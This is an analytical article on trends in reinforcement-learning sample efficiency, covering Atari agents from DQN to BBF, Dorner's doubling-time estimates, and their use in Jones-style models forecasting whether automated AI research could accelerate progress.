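Agents needed fewer samples over time to match DQN, but the largest Atari projects increased the number of frames they used per game 450-fold between 2015 and 2020 to set new records. In 2018, for example, Ape-X used hundreds of processor cores to process 22.8 billion frames in five days.

This growth does not mean that agents became less efficient. When frames are easy to generate, collecting more of them is often a good use of extra computing power. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) found that, for an on-policy algorithm in two simulated games, the best way to use ten times the computation was to use about 2.7 times as much on each frame and collect about 3.7 times as many frames.

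The best median score doubled every 12 months with unlimited frames and every 23 months with 200 million frames. From these doubling times, Dorner concludes that using more samples accounted for about half the progress in record scores. He attributes the other half to better algorithms and more computation per sample.

The arithmetic works only on a logarithmic scale. Over five years, a score that starts at 100% reaches 3,200% if it doubles every 12 months and about 610% if it doubles every 23 months. Measured in percentage points, progress at a fixed number of frames would make up only a sixth of the total. Neither scale is obviously the right one. Zheng and colleagues found that average scores predicted the results of larger training runs poorly, and that a rating based on how often one agent outscored another predicted them much better.

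A second problem is that the gains from more frames and from better algorithms depend on each other. Judging from DQN's training curve, Dorner finds it unclear whether billions of frames would have improved its score at all. If not, more frames alone would have achieved very little in 2015, and they became useful only with later algorithms. The share of the improvement attributed to frames then depends on whether one adds them before or after the better algorithms.

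Comparing the same system at two sample counts avoids some of this difficulty. Dorner's rates imply that 100 times as many frames should multiply the score by about 3.6. MuZero's mean score was roughly 2,100% with 200 million frames and 5,000% with 20 billion, a factor of 2.4. At that rate, additional frames would explain about a third of the logarithmic growth in record scores. This is probably an underestimate, because the version trained on fewer frames reused old samples more, and Dorner's rates are for medians rather than means. "About half" is therefore a plausible rough figure for the later algorithms, but not for DQN.

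## The trend after 2020 and its use in forecasting

Dorner stopped collecting data in August 2020, so later results can test the trend. The first major one came in November 2021, when Ye, Liu and colleagues presented EfficientZero in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*.

### 500 times less data

EfficientZero is a version of MuZero that learns each game from 400,000 frames, the two hours of play allowed in the Atari 100k benchmark. DQN used 200 million frames, 500 times as many. On the benchmark's 26 games, EfficientZero's median score, the measure Dorner uses, was 109% of human performance, compared with 96% for DQN. Its mean score was 194%, compared with 220% for DQN.

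Ye and colleagues made three changes to MuZero to create EfficientZero. First, MuZero's learned model was trained only on rewards, values and the choice of actions, which gave it little to learn from. EfficientZero also compares the state it predicted with its own encoding of the next screen, an encoding of at least a few hundred numbers. Second, it predicts the total reward over several steps instead of the reward at each step. In Pong, for example, it is easy to foresee that a motionless paddle will miss the ball, but hard to say in which frame the point will be lost. Third, it uses the learned model to correct for the outdated policy that collected the older samples.

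A 500-fold gain is almost exactly nine doublings, or one every nine months over the 81 months since DQN's publication in February 2015. At Dorner's estimated doubling time for DQN's score, 10.8 months, the gain by then would have been about 180-fold, so EfficientZero was roughly 16 months ahead of the trend. Dorner commented in an online discussion that the improvement did not seem extremely off-trend, but was a bit more than he would have expected that year.

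Another participant called "500 times less data" clickbait, because DQN was an old baseline and newer agents already needed far fewer samples. This is a fair complaint about EfficientZero's own contribution, but a trend that starts with DQN has to be measured from DQN. The choice of games is a more serious problem, because developers of sample-efficient agents had been working on these 26 relatively easy games for two years, and their methods might have done less well on the rest.

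### The other 29 games

Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2023), in *Bigger, Better, Faster*, checked this with an agent called BBF. Unlike EfficientZero, BBF does not plan with a learned model. It is based on DQN and Rainbow, but has a much larger network and makes eight updates per decision, 32 times as many as DQN. Enlarging the network alone was not enough, and it made the performance of BBF's immediate predecessor collapse. BBF copes partly by regularly moving its weights towards random values, to avoid overfitting to its early experience. After each of these resets, it calculates its targets by looking ten steps ahead to learn quickly, then gradually shortens this to three steps to learn more accurately.

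Schwarzer and colleagues developed BBF on the usual 26 games and then ran it on 29 others. They made the games less predictable by having them repeat the previous action a quarter of the time. The 29 new games were much harder, but they were harder for DQN too. After two hours of play, BBF roughly matched DQN on both groups, and most of its design choices helped even more on the new games.

Schwarzer and colleagues give two figures for how much less play BBF needs than DQN. One compares BBF with DQN after 256 hours of play, about 128 times as much as BBF had, and the other with DQN after 500 times as much. Both can be right if DQN's score hardly rose after the first 256 hours. Over the 99 months from February 2015 to May 2023, a 500-fold improvement implies a doubling time of 11 months, almost the same as Dorner's 10.8, and a 128-fold improvement implies 14 months, which is still within his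 range for Atari.

BBF's result is better evidence for the trend than EfficientZero's, because it covers nearly all the games in Dorner's set and comes almost three years after his data end. The measurements differ slightly, though, because Schwarzer and colleagues report the interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of all runs) instead of the score on the median game. Part of BBF's gain also comes from extra computation per sample.

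### Records since BBF

Progress on Atari 100k then seems to have slowed. Even before BBF, one online commentator had expected a quick improvement of at least 25% on EfficientZero, but conceded a little over a year later that it still held the record. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, names BBF as the best algorithm on the benchmark. In May 2026, *Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models* (2026) reported a new best interquartile mean, using an agent that learns inside its own model of the game. In November 2026, *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) still used BBF as its example of what larger networks can achieve with two hours of play.

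These results are hard to place on Dorner's trend line because everyone who uses the benchmark stops training at 400,000 frames and compares scores. An agent with a higher final score probably passed DQN's level sooner, but the score does not show how much sooner.

Pan and Schölkopf (2026), in *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, provide a comparison at a higher level of skill. Their agent tries to separate the part of a reward earned by its own actions from the part due to chance. On 47 games, it matched Rainbow after 20 million frames, a tenth of what Rainbow had used. This is unlikely to be the record. If it were, sample efficiency at Rainbow's level would have doubled only about every two and a half years since 2017. By 2023, BBF needed only 4 million frames to match what Rainbow achieves after 80 million. Pan and Schölkopf's versions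 with larger networks also scored higher than Rainbow after 20 million frames, so they had presumably overtaken it earlier.

### Six minutes of play

An exponential trend in samples cannot continue for long, because no agent can learn from less than one sample. Dorner noted that his trend line for scoring 400 points on Walker Walk, with a doubling time of 4.5 months, reaches a single sample within six and a half years, in 2027. By December 2026 the line is down to a handful of samples, so an agent would have to walk well enough to earn 400 out of 1,000 points after seeing a few images of the walker and making a few movements. Dorner considered learning from a single sample "most likely impossible".

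Actual agents are far from this. In 2021, Ye and colleagues tested EfficientZero on control from pixels, using a benchmark that allows 100,000 steps. On some tasks the agent beat a version of SAC that had access to state data, which they counted as a success. The recent robot-arm systems whose developers counted steps still needed around 30,000, even when starting from human demonstrations. The tasks are different, but the gap is about four orders of magnitude.

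The Atari line falls more slowly, so it takes longer to reach implausible values. Starting from DQN's 200 million frames and halving every 10.8 months, it reaches about 22,000 frames in December 2026, which is six minutes of play, or 5,500 decisions. Atari 100k allows 18 times as much, about two hours. Some of the newest agents may pass DQN's level well before the two hours are up, so the real gap could be smaller. But to stay on the line, agents would have had to become about 16 times as efficient since BBF, and none of the later results above shows a gain that large. Progress on Atari therefore stayed close to the trend until 2023 and has probably slowed since.

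In a 2016 survey, AI experts estimated when an AI system would outperform human novices on half of the Atari games after 20 minutes of play. They gave a 50% chance that this would happen within five years, but when the question was worded differently, they gave a 25% chance that it would take at least 20. DQN had beaten professional testers on 47% of the games, so this milestone is close to matching DQN with 72,000 frames. Dorner's line reaches that point in the spring of 2025. One participant in the 2021 discussion guessed that EfficientZero might already have passed the survey's milestone, since novices are much weaker than professional testers. The guess assumed that EfficientZero's score rose in a straight line.

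Dorner gives several reasons why the pace might change. The first commercial uses of reinforcement learning outside simulators could speed up progress, because companies would save money by using fewer samples. Progress could slow as algorithms approach fundamental limits on how much they can learn from each sample, or if much of the past improvement came from tuning, which has diminishing returns and often has to be repeated for each new task.

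Wide commercial use could eventually make sample efficiency less important, because it would produce huge stores of experience from which new agents could learn without acting. Dorner expects slower progress in this kind of learning, known as offline reinforcement learning, since better exploration cannot help an agent that learns only from existing data. He also expects more pretraining on related data. An agent that could already walk might need very few samples to learn a new gait. Like the human testers, such an agent would start with prior knowledge, so its result would not be comparable with that of DQN, which started from random weights.

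### From a doubling time to a forecast

Forecasters became interested in Dorner's estimate because they wanted to know whether AI progress would accelerate if AI systems took over AI research. The answer depends partly on how much research it takes to double the efficiency of software, which researchers have measured in only a few areas. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) studied several of these areas, including reinforcement learning, in *Estimating Idea Production*. All three worked at Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI.

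They used an equation that the economist Charles Jones had introduced in 1995 to describe how research raises productivity:

(1/*A*) · d*A*/d*t* = θ · *A*^(−β) · *I*^λ

The left side is the growth rate of efficiency *A*. On the right, *I* is the research input, such as the number of researchers, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much progress increases when more researchers work at the same time, and it is below 1 if they duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how much harder progress becomes as efficiency rises.

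The returns to research effort are *r* = λ/β. Suppose that efficiency and research input both grow exponentially, at rates *g*A and *g*I. The left side of the equation is then constant, so the growth of *I*^λ must exactly offset the decline of *A*^(−β). This requires λ · *g*I = β · *g*A, and therefore

*r* = *g*A / *g*I

In other words, *r* is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles once.

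Suppose that AI systems do all the research and that *A* measures how much research they can do with a given amount of computing power. If computing power stays constant, *I* is proportional to *A*, and the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(λ−β). With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, *r* is 2, and each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by 41%. Each doubling then comes sooner than the last, and in the model, efficiency becomes infinite within a finite time. With λ = 1 and β = 2, *r* is 0.5, and each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate, so growth slows toward zero. The boundary between the two cases is *r* = 1.

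For reinforcement learning, Erdil and colleagues had only one figure for *A*, Dorner's doubling time of 11 months, which they applied to the years 2015 to 2019. For *I*, they counted how many different people had written papers on reinforcement learning in OpenAlex, a database of academic publications. One growth rate is not enough to determine the equation's unknowns, so they began with a deliberately vague assumption, which put *r* between 0.03 and 37.5 with 90% probability, and updated it on the single observation. This gave a median of 1.58, with a 90% interval from 0.46 to 3.67. Simply dividing the two growth rates gave 1.66.

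### How much depends on 11 months

The interval includes values well below 1 and well above it, so this estimate does not settle whether progress would accelerate. It also assumes a doubling time of 11 months. A ratio of 1.66 then means that the number of authors doubled about every 18.3 months. Dividing 18.3 months by Dorner's other doubling times gives different ratios, which do not appear in the paper by Erdil and colleagues. The ratio is about 1.0 with his 18 months for C51's score, about 1.8 with his 10 months for Double DQN's score, and 3.7 with his average of 5 months for control from pixels. Changing the performance threshold on Atari can therefore move the simple ratio from clearly above 1 to about 1.

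In a 2024 paper on language models, Ho and colleagues gave Dorner's range of doubling times as 5 to 18 months. His own estimates run from just under 4 months to 24, so the quoted range leaves out both the fastest pixel-based tasks and the slowest state-based one.

The count of authors is no more certain. Erdil and colleagues warn that a narrow measure of research input often grows much faster than a broad one, because it starts from a lower base. Their count includes everyone who published on reinforcement learning, not only those working on sample efficiency. If that smaller group grew faster than the whole field, the true *r* is lower than estimated.

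The simple ratio can be far off, as it was in computer chess. For Stockfish, a leading chess program, Erdil and colleagues had 255 measurements of efficiency and a daily record of the tests that its developers ran. Dividing the growth rates gave an *r* of 2.4, but fitting the equation to the full data gave 0.83. The same proportional error in reinforcement learning would turn 1.66 into about 0.6. Dorner's records could in principle also provide a series of measurements, but at most thresholds the records change only a few times.

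### The wrong kind of efficiency

Even a precise value of *r* for sample efficiency would not answer the question about automated research. Epoch AI's summary of the work, *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, notes that sample efficiency does not exactly match the kind of progress in the model. In the model, better software lets the same computers do more research. Using fewer samples does not necessarily have this effect. BBF, for example, increased the number of updates 32-fold. Epoch AI gives more weight to the chess estimate and concludes that the data are not strong evidence that software progress could accelerate on its own.

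In 2025, Ho and a co-author criticised this whole line of research, including their own estimates. They argued that counts of papers or authors miss ideas from neighbouring fields, and that a single average growth rate reveals little about how progress changed over time. They also objected to the equation, which Jones devised for an economy where the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year. Automation might multiply research input many times over within a few years. The equation sets no limit on how much research can happen in parallel, so with enough researchers it would predict almost unlimited progress in five minutes, even though experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

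Their correction for computing power has the largest effect. Researchers also need computers for their experiments, and Ho and the co-author estimated from OpenAI's spending that computing makes up about two-thirds of the research input. If AI systems multiply only the remaining third, the effective value of *r* is a third of the original estimate. All their estimates would then be below 1, with the median for reinforcement learning falling from 1.58 to about 0.5.

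They still included reinforcement learning among their examples and followed the 2024 method, but counted papers instead of authors, so that estimate probably still relies on Dorner's figure. For language models, they used other measures of efficiency and OpenAI's growth in staff and computing. They concluded that further statistical analysis of such data would add little and proposed experiments instead, such as giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they discover.

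One reader of their post suggested studying what prevents AI systems from doing research, and listed data efficiency as a possible obstacle. Sample efficiency may be more useful to forecasters when treated as such an obstacle, since it affects whether an AI system could learn a job in which every trial is slow or expensive.
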